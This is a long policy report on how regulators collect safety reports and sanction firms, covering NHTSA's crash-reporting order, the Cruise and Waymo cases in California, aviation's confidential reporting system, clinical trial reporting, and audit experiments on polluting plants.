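The 2025 amendment mostly loosened the rules. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that officials often did not follow up one-day reports for several days, and that most companies contacted the agency directly after a serious crash anyway. A deadline much shorter than the regulator's own response time burdens companies for little benefit. Removing towing as a trigger for reporting level 2 crashes is harder to defend, and Consumer Reports criticised it at the time. A car can be too damaged to drive even if no airbag went off and nobody needed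 hospital treatment.

When NHTSA sought to renew the reporting requirement in 2026, it received 14 comments, mostly in favour. The agency kept the order unchanged and rejected requests to add mileage, near misses and independent verification (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The order expires in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counts 3,773 filings about self-driving systems up to August 2026, covering 2,668 separate incidents on public roads in which the system was confirmed to be on. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla alone has reported nearly 4,000 crashes involving level 2 systems, about 85% of the industry's total. NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and estimates that they will cost the whole industry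 about $2.4 million a year in staff time, which is very cheap for a national warning system.

### What do the reports leave out?

A company can only report the crashes it knows about. Robotaxi operators watch their fleets closely, but most level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some send little data back to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good remote data may report more crashes than one that depends on customers' complaints. Tesla's 85% share may partly reflect this difference in data, as well as the greater distance its customers drive with the software on. The order also gives companies little reason to look harder for crashes, because it requires them to report new information they receive but not to seek it out.

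The order does not collect mileage either, so a rise in crashes could mean that a system is getting worse or just that more people are using it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data like these are good for spotting failures but can't support comparisons between companies. NHTSA largely agrees. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it can ask for mileage once it has opened an investigation. That is reasonable for finding defects in a particular car, but the agency can't tell from the reports alone which company most needs investigating.

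The public sees less than NHTSA does. Companies may claim confidentiality for the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative describing the crash. NHTSA keeps these details confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. By February 2026, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had been in at least 14 incidents, and Tesla had withheld the narrative for all of them, according to Electrek (2026).

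NHTSA can still read all of this, so the main loss is a check by outsiders. A witness who could compare Tesla's account with what happened never sees that account. Lambert has been matching the remaining details, such as the city and time, to fatal crashes reported in the local press.

Published narratives can also be unreliable. Jang compared them with the fixed fields in the same reports, where companies record facts such as injuries. Of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, at least 18 had narratives that did not mention one. Jang also used an AI model to infer from the narratives which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage suggested that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven. Jang attributes this to the model picking up the company's framing of events.

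Fixed fields are harder to slant, but companies fill them in differently. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise listed a remote operator. A researcher who counted only the "None" entries from 2021 to 2024 would find 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most such reports were then due within one or five days of the company learning of the crash. Many of the late reports arrived in a single batch. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

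That October, the agency sent Tesla a list of more than 100 reports and asked when it had first learned of each crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) also asked for a history of system outages and an explanation of why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which The Independent had covered. Tesla had listed "Employee Verbal Notification" or the NTSB as the source for some of its reports, which suggests that its automatic systems had missed those crashes.

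Tesla sent a first response in November. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), it asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently, arguing in part that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand.

The reporting deadline runs from when a company has notice of a crash, so a long gap between crash and report does not prove a breach. Whether Tesla breached the order may depend on whether unread data on its own servers counted as notice. The order's definition covers information from "any internal or external source", which favours NHTSA. If unread data did not count, a company could delay its duty to report by not reading its own records.

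Officials could spot the late reports by comparing two dates, but for the crash that Tesla had not reported they relied on a newspaper.

### What did the order make possible?

Before 2021, manufacturers' regular reports to NHTSA came quarterly, covered deaths and injuries only when someone had alleged a defect, and did not show which cars had automation. The agency says it has used reports on cars with level 2 automation, filed under its 2021 order, in many investigations.

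One of these cases is about how FSD handles glare, dust and other conditions that impair its cameras. In March 2026 NHTSA moved it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars, the last stage before the agency can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and cites reports filed under the order for seven of them. Six more recent reports may be related.

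The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the relevant software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Preparing the report may have prompted the fix, or a single internal review may have led to both. At least one of the seven reports NHTSA cites is also on the agency's list of reports that may have been late. NHTSA added that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

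Reports under the order also contributed to a 2024 investigation of Waymo cars that had hit gates, chains and similar objects. Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles over the fault in 2025. NHTSA also uses complaints and news coverage, so it might have opened some of these investigations without the order, though probably later.

Researchers can use the reports to compare driverless cars with human drivers even without mileage data. Every rear-end crash between two vehicles has one that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers as a group do both equally often. Jang found that in rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. If abrupt braking makes other drivers run into them more often, this comparison makes driverless cars look safer than they are.

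### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on the FAA's behalf.

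Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can voluntarily send NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the date-stamped strip to the reporter. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database.

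The FAA may not use these reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. It can still discover a violation in some other way. If it does, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
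- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. The protection from penalties is worth having only because the FAA might discover the violation by other means. This lenient reporting system therefore depends on a stricter enforcement system operating beside it.

The ASRS has received more than two million reports, which can show that a hazard exists and how people run into it, for example when two runway signs are easy to confuse. NASA warns that users can't work out from the reports how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report and nobody verifies most of what they write. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but too much else has changed for anyone to say how much of the improvement is due to the ASRS.

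### Clinical trial results

For medical research, American law threatens fines instead of offering immunity. Since 2007, sponsors of many drug and medical device trials have had to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

Compliance with the legal duty to report clinical trial results has been poor. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably covered by the law. Only 13.4% reported results within a year, and 38.3% had reported by September 2013. New regulations clarified the duty from January 2017. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre,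 2020) found that 40.9% of 4,209 later trials met the deadline and 63.8% had reported at all. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. By the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful and had fined nobody. The daily fine accrues only if a sponsor hasn't corrected the violation within 30 days of a notice, so a sponsor that never receives a notice never owes it. In the formula for when a breach is profitable, the fine (F) is large, but the probability of having to pay it (p) is close to zero.

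But the formula doesn't explain why about two-fifths of trials reported on time when nobody was paying fines. DeVito and colleagues found that drug and device companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and that sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few. Experienced staff may matter as much as the fear of a penalty. The FDA sends preliminary letters before a formal notice and has reported that most recipients then comply, which suggests that many sponsors had neglected to report rather than refused to.

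Sponsors have to register a clinical trial when it begins, so researchers could measure compliance by checking which registered trials were missing results. Nobody has a comparable list of the crashes that car companies should have reported, or of incidents inside AI companies.

### Reporting to learn and reporting to punish

| | Crash-reporting order | ASRS | Clinical trial results |
|---|---|---|---|
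| Trigger | Listed types of crash with automation on | Any safety concern, voluntarily | End of a covered trial |
| Deadline | Five days, or monthly | Ten days to earn protection | Usually one year |
| Protection for the reporter | Confidentiality for three items | Anonymity and a waiver of penalties | None from penalties |
| Independent cross-check | Police reports, press and complaints | None as a rule | Public register of trials |
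| Use of penalties | Cruise fined over incomplete reports; Tesla under audit | Waived for honest mistakes | No fines by the end of 2024 |

Frank reports are the most useful for preventing accidents, and they are also the best evidence against the people who write them. If a regulator punishes people for what they admit, they will admit less. But if reporting always brought immunity, a company could deliberately take a risk and avoid the consequences by reporting it.

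In 2001, Denmark changed its aviation law to make failing to report an offence and to protect those who did report from punishment, except in cases such as accidents and gross negligence. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on flight safety, reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. Most of the increase came from less serious events. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, still a large increase for events that controllers already had good reason to report.

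American aviation separates learning from incidents and enforcement by giving them to different bodies. NASA collects people's reports of their own mistakes. Operators must notify the NTSB of accidents immediately, but the NTSB can't fine anyone, and courts may not admit its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The FAA enforces the rules with evidence it obtains elsewhere.

NHTSA uses the same reports to spot defects and to build cases that can end in a recall. These uses conflict less than they might seem to, because a crash does not in itself violate the agency's reporting order. But a company that reports promptly may still face an expensive recall, which gives it a reason to hide the crash. Hiding a crash does violate the order, and the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh that incentive.

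Extending the ASRS waiver to companies would be risky because a company may profit from launching a product too early, whereas a pilot gains nothing from misreading a runway sign. The waiver excludes deliberate violations, but it is much harder to establish whether a company acted deliberately than whether a pilot did. Protecting individual employees who report is easier to justify, since they rarely share in the profits from the risk.

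### Which features have evidence behind them?

The clinical trial figures are strong evidence that a large fine does not produce compliance if the regulator never imposes it. They don't show what regular fines would achieve, because nobody has tried them. The Danish figures support protecting people who report, although they come from one small profession, and the law changed both the protection and the duty to report at the same time. Jang's comparison supports using fixed fields instead of narratives, at least for facts that a company can record without much judgment.

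The evidence for other features is mainly practitioners' experience. NHTSA believes that a five-day deadline works as well as a one-day deadline, but it has not published a comparison of investigations under the two rules. Pilots' wariness of the FAA is a plausible reason for having NASA receive reports, but no comparison isolates the benefit of using an outside body. Many safety specialists also believe that collecting reports of near misses prevents accidents. That is plausible, but more reports can also add work for analysts without changing what operators do.

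The dispute over independent verification would be fairly easy to settle. NHTSA rejected it partly because it would delay reports, but officials could verify a sample afterwards. Suppose they took 200 serious crashes from police files, obtained the cars' data, and confirmed that automation had been on in 80. If the manufacturer had reported 60 of those 80, its reporting rate would be about 75%, and its 3,000 reports would imply roughly 4,000 reportable crashes. The estimated rate would be too high if companies are more likely to learn of crashes that the police attend, but it would give NHTSA a first measurement of how many crashes go unreported.

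## Does suspending or revoking a permit change what firms do?

NHTSA can fine a car company for a missing crash report, but it has no permit to take away. California's DMV can withdraw a company's permit, which stops the risky activity whether or not the company agrees, and may also lead that company and others that are watching to behave better in future. Regulators can easily see whether the cars are off the road, but any later improvement in behavior is much harder to attribute to the withdrawal, because a company in trouble with one regulator is often in trouble with several, and with its investors too.

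### The Cruise crash

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The engineering firm Exponent found that the Cruise car misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop and dragged her about 20 feet. A map error kept the car from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane. The woman was seriously injured, and the Nissan's driver fled.

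By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some of those who briefed officials that day. This comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Different audiences got quite different accounts:

| Audience | On 3 October | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video over a poor connection; Cruise did not mention the dragging | Full video within hours, but a first written report without the dragging |
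| DMV | Video, though the two sides disagree about how much; Cruise did not mention the dragging | Learned of it from another agency |
| CPUC | Declined an offer to see the video, according to Cruise employees | Requested data on 5 October and got a response on 19 October |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Full video and a discussion of the dragging | |
| Journalists | A clip that stopped just before the Cruise car hit her | Cruise never told them about the dragging |

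The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The DMV might have chosen a milder penalty if the crash had been the only issue. In August it had asked for a smaller fleet after the collision with the fire engine, and this time another driver had caused the first impact.

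### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators. Cruise's staff had planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. When the connection faltered, nobody told the officials what they might have missed. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Quinn Emanuel also criticised poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

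Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any regulators. Its forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. The finding that Cruise played or tried to play the full video therefore depends heavily on the memories of people with a reason to remember it that way. But Cruise showed the San Francisco police footage of the dragging on the same day, which it probably would not have done if it were determined to hide it.

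Cruise's written reports are more damaging than its oral briefings. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report, its first to NHTSA about the crash, left out the dragging. Cruise's January 2024 summary of the Quinn Emanuel findings had applied the finding on intent to the oral briefings of 3 October. That finding may still be right about the briefings, but it doesn't cover everything Cruise told its regulators.

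### The fines and GM's exit

Cruise's fines came much later than the suspension and were small:

- In June 2024 the CPUC imposed a penalty of $112,500, after Cruise had offered $75,000.
- In September 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports and required it to report on its operations for at least two years.
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine in a deferred prosecution agreement.

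The three fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise had lost more than $700 million in the three months before the crash, or roughly $7.6 million a day, so the fines equal less than seven hours of losses.

The suspension had a much larger effect. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, although only California had ordered it to stop. It later paused supervised and manual driving too. In November it recalled its software, and its chief executive resigned. Nine more people left in December over the response to the crash, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. Cruise then cut about a quarter of its workforce.

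The recall might have happened without the DMV, since NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 16 October. But the national halt followed the suspension so closely that the suspension was probably its main cause.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, nearly 14 months after the suspension, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on the business since 2016. Cruise had restarted some supervised driving by then but never resumed its driverless service.

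The suspension probably contributed to GM's decision to stop funding Cruise, because it cut Cruise off from its main market while Waymo kept growing, to 150,000 paid rides a week by October 2024. But robotaxi companies also fail without losing a permit. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022 because they no longer wanted to pay for it, and GM had similar reasons to stop.

### Pony.ai's two permits

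The DMV had taken permits away before. Pony.ai, a self-driving company that operates mainly in China, received a California permit for driverless testing in May 2021. On 28 October one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont. Nobody was hurt and no other vehicle was involved, but the DMV suspended the driverless permit 22 days later.

A software check had wrongly detected a fault in the car's location data and shut down the driving system. At NHTSA's request, Pony.ai recalled the three cars with that software in March 2022. The suspension kept Pony.ai's driverless cars off the road while the company found the cause, but the federal agency's request explains the recall at least as well as the suspension does.

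In May 2022 the California DMV revoked Pony.ai's only remaining testing permit, which covered testing with a safety driver. Officials reviewing the company's application to renew the permit had found numerous infractions on its safety drivers' driving records, which Pony.ai had failed to monitor.

The DMV issues driving licences, so it already held those records and did not depend on Pony.ai to disclose them. With Cruise, it had to learn the crucial fact from another agency. The revocation also shows the value of permits that expire, because the renewal application gave officials a reason to check, which a permanent permit like the Texas authorisation does not.

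It is less clear what Pony.ai learned from losing its permits. The company had just obtained a taxi licence for its self-driving cars in Guangzhou, China, so it could do without California more easily than Cruise could.

### Tesla and the name "Autopilot"

The DMV also licenses car manufacturers and dealers, and it used those licences against Tesla. In November 2023 it accused the company of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website had promised short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars needed constant supervision.

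An administrative law judge held a hearing in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. In December the California DMV accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturer licence suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

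Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that neither suspension would take effect (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). The announcement came 63 days after the decision and 27 months after the accusations.

Tesla sells well over 100,000 cars a year in California, so a 30-day suspension would have delayed more than 8,000 sales. Changing some marketing was far cheaper. In Becker's formula, the penalty was large compared with the gain from keeping the name, and by December 2025 it was almost certain to be imposed if Tesla didn't change it.

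The threat probably determined when Tesla dropped the Autopilot name, but Tesla had another reason to drop it. In January 2026 it stopped including Autopilot as a standard feature in new cars, which encouraged customers to subscribe to FSD. Tesla had already renamed the more expensive product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", after the accusations but long before the decision. Private lawsuits over its advertising may have contributed to that earlier change.

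The case changed how Tesla described its cars, but not how they drove, how the DMV classified them or which permits Tesla needed.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and the following spring its cars began driving into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in, describes six cases in Phoenix in April of cars driving past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a construction zone. Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

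According to the recall filing, Waymo's own safety committee restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV's spokesman also referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" following the May incidents, but did not say who had imposed the restrictions. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated the software on all those capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026)).

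On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to hold it back (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The agency found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the earlier fixes. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. When the order became public on 17 November, the company announced that it had extended the pause in freeway rides beyond the Bay Area and Los Angeles to Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis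 on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The order probably influenced the national pause, but Waymo might have stopped in November without it. Waymo had also paused freeway rides nationwide in May. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that the company was also under federal scrutiny, partly because its cars had failed to yield to school buses in Austin.

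The order clearly changed who decides when the cars can return. Waymo's safety committee set the terms of the spring restrictions described in the filing, and the repairs proved inadequate, but this time the company has to satisfy the DMV.

### Was the order proportionate?

Waymo's best argument against the order is its safety record. The company reports that, over more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, said that the software and cars keep changing, so figures from past miles may not describe the current system (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

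These figures are also a poor defense of freeway driving because they average over all kinds of driving. Most of it was probably on ordinary streets, since the freeway service was new and had been interrupted. A car can be much safer than a human on average and still be dangerous in one uncommon situation. Human drivers crash in construction zones too, and such crashes kill roughly 900 people a year in the United States. But Waymo's cars share their software, so they are more likely than human drivers to repeat each other's mistakes, and seven of them made this one on the same day.

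The absence of injuries is also weak evidence. In the known cases from April, May and November, 16 cars entered construction zones. Even if none of them hit anything, the collision risk could be as high as 17% per entry, since the chance of 16 entries without a collision would still be about 5% (0.83¹⁶). The uncertainty is even greater because several cars probably reacted to the same closure in the same way.

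The order had fairly modest downsides. Waymo could keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel and running its service on surface streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week across its markets. Riders faced longer trips, and some may have switched to driving themselves, which could be more dangerous if Waymo's overall safety figures are right. However, the people at risk in the construction zones were workers who had not chosen to use the service.

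The DMV had good reason not to limit its order to the hours or stretches of road with planned construction. Waymo's earlier repair already included measures to identify planned construction zones, and its cars still drove into one in November.

Limiting the order to freeways fit the DMV's finding of imminent hazard, which was about freeway construction zones, and the incidents it cited would not have justified closing the whole service. One could still argue that the order was too narrow, because the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can respond safely to emergency vehicles, which they also meet on city streets, and the trouble with school buses in Austin had nothing to do with freeways.

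On balance, the freeway order looks proportionate. Its weakest feature is the vague condition for lifting it. Waymo must show that it has taken "effective corrective actions", but the DMV has not announced a timetable or said how low the failure rate must be. A restriction that is reasonable for two months could become hard to defend if it lasts a year because nobody has defined what Waymo must achieve.

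### California's new powers

The Waymo order was a targeted restriction, a type of sanction the DMV gained the power to impose in April 2026. The DMV can also use these restrictions to limit speed or driving in bad weather. In a background paper, the California State Assembly (2026) calls the new rules the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

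In 2023 the DMV could only ask Cruise to run fewer cars. Under the 2026 rules it could have ordered the reduction.

Police can also send manufacturers notices of noncompliance, but these are a weaker tool because they carry no fine of their own. They are mainly useful as a record. If officers in several cities report the same illegal turn, the DMV can see a pattern without waiting for the company to report it, and can base a restriction on those reports.

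The power to demand information addresses the problem that arose with Cruise, where the argument was about what officials had seen on a screen at a meeting on 3 October 2023. If officials demand all footage of a crash in writing, the only question is whether the company answered the demand. This works best when officials know what to ask for, and at the time they did not know that the car had moved again. But a standard demand for all recordings from before the crash until the car was towed away would still have covered the dragging.

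Local emergency officials can also act during an incident, without waiting for a permit hearing. According to the California DMV, they can declare an area off limits to self-driving cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of being notified. If a car violates the boundary, its company can face a restriction or suspension. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.

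Officials who have a milder sanction available may also use it to avoid a harder decision. If a company has deceived the regulator, limiting its fleet to 50 cars doesn't make its next report more reliable. Under the new rules, fully suspending Cruise would still be easier to justify than partially suspending it, because the DMV could no longer trust what the company told it about any of its cars.

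### The cap on Boeing's production

The FAA made a similar choice after the panel blew off a 737 MAX on 5 January 2024. It grounded the aircraft of that type with the same panel until they had passed inspection by the airlines. On 24 January, it told Boeing it would not allow any increase in MAX production, so Boeing could keep building up to the existing limit of 38 aircraft a month.

The FAA's cap of 38 aircraft a month targeted a plausible cause of the defects. Boeing had thousands of unfilled orders and earned most of its money on delivery, so it had a strong reason to hurry. Under the cap, it gained less from moving unfinished planes down the line. The FAA also made higher output conditional on better quality control, and tracked measures such as how much work Boeing completed out of sequence.

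But Boeing stayed below the limit for more than a year. It delivered 265 aircraft of the 737 family in 2024, or about 22 a month. It had slowed the line to deal with quality problems, suppliers were late, and a strike closed its factories for seven weeks that autumn. Production reached 38 a month around May 2025, and the FAA raised the limit to 42 in October after inspecting the production lines.

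So the cap directly limited output for only about five months. It may still have affected Boeing's plans earlier, because managers knew they would need the FAA's approval to speed up. But closer inspections, a new chief executive and pressure from airlines could also explain better work in the factories, and Boeing would have had to slow down in 2024 even without the cap.

Such a cap is useful to a regulator because it can last. The FAA kept the limit at 38 for 21 months without putting Boeing or its customers out of business. Few regulators could ground a country's most common type of airliner for that long over quality problems, however serious.

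### What the sanctions can explain

| Sanction | Delay | What followed | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai's driverless permit suspended | 22 days after the crash | Driverless tests stopped; recall of three cars | NHTSA's request for the recall |
| Cruise's driverless permits suspended | 22 days after the crash | National halt within two days; new management | Federal investigation, losses |
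| Threat to Tesla's licences | 25 months after the accusations | Name dropped within 63 days | Push to sell FSD subscriptions |
| Waymo barred from freeways | Six days after the Route 101 incident | Freeway rides paused nationwide | Waymo's own safety process, federal scrutiny |
| Boeing's production capped | 19 days after the accident | No increase above 38 a month until October 2025 | Supply problems, strike, inspections |

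There is strong evidence that these sanctions stop an activity, but little evidence that they improve a company's conduct afterwards. Uber's cars left San Francisco the morning after their registrations were revoked in 2016. Cruise closed its service before anyone could see whether its new managers would be more open with regulators. Waymo's record in 2026 gives reason for caution, because a recall and a pause of more than two months did not prevent the same kind of failure.

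Waymo's order came much faster than Cruise's suspension. The 2026 rules may be part of the reason, since officials can sign a limited order with less hesitation. But Waymo's fault had also been known since the spring, and the company did not dispute the basic facts, whereas the DMV had to discover what was missing from Cruise's account.

Cruise and Waymo both stopped in states that had not ordered them to, while Uber moved its cars to Arizona. This is probably because California had found Cruise's and Waymo's cars unsafe, whereas Uber's dispute was about whether it needed a permit, which Arizona did not require. An official finding that cars are unsafe is harder to escape by changing states, because the same software is running in Phoenix. If someone is hurt there, a jury will learn that the company knew about the hazard.

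How much a company needs the permit also matters. Theranos had little to sell once it could not test blood. Tesla could not easily do without its California sales, so the threat of a suspension was enough to change its behavior. Pony.ai still had its business in China, and Cruise had a wealthy parent company that kept it in business for more than a year without a driverless permit.

The condition for avoiding or ending a sanction affects what the company changes. Tesla had to stop using a word in its marketing, which was easy to do and check. Waymo's condition concerns how its cars will behave in situations they have not yet encountered, so the DMV will need a statistical standard. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would have to encounter about 3,000 closures without entering any. Waymo could start counting these encounters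 now with safety drivers on board, and simulate the kinds of closure its cars rarely meet. The DMV would still have to decide how far to trust the simulations.

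## What do experiments show about audits, inspections and fines?

Nobody can say for certain what Cruise, Tesla or Boeing would have done without the sanctions against them, because each is a single case. Economists have learned more from factories and other workplaces, where a regulator oversees thousands of similar sites and can treat some differently from others. In a randomised trial, chance decides which sites get the stricter treatment, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. Other studies compare similar sites that happened to be treated differently because of a rule or a calendar. They are weaker evidence than a trial, but much better than a single case.

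### Who pays the auditor?

A third-party auditor is an outside body that checks a firm's compliance. The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the firm.

Heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state's pollution board. An auditor who files false readings can lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

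Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, and about half of them stayed in the ordinary system. For the rest, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
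- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also rechecked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, where the auditors did not expect rechecks. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

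Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the ordinary system falsely showed compliance, and the reform cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed system, so better auditors joining the trial can't explain the improvement.

Actual pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit is 30. But the share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts.

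The pollution board's enforcement practices probably explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off power in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over a limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits made every violator more likely to be caught, but only the worst polluters were likely to face serious penalties.

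The pollution result is less secure than the result for false readings. It depends partly on a few plants in the ordinary system with extremely high pollution levels, and capping those levels reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The trial also can't separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. Duflo and colleagues point out that the effect might also shrink after two years if the engineers began colluding with the auditors they were checking.

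A reform in China went wrong in roughly this way, although the cities being monitored neither chose nor paid the monitors. Chinese cities used to run their own air quality stations, and the readings counted towards their leaders' promotion. Automatic equipment made it harder to invent numbers, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found that reported pollution rose when cities switched to it. But officials could still spray water near a sensor, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. So in 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid.

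The cities could still buy other things from those firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the chance of a city giving a contract to its own monitor rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, the city's stations recorded cleaner air while satellite data showed no change, and officials took fewer enforcement actions against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. By a rough calculation, the contracts cancelled 65% to 130% of any improvement the reform had brought in those cities.

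Cities chose when to sign the contracts, so this was not a randomised trial, and satellite measurements are less precise than ground measurements. But if the air had improved as much as the station readings showed, the satellites should have detected at least some of the change. Taking away a firm's power to hire its auditor is not enough if the firm can reward the auditor with other business.

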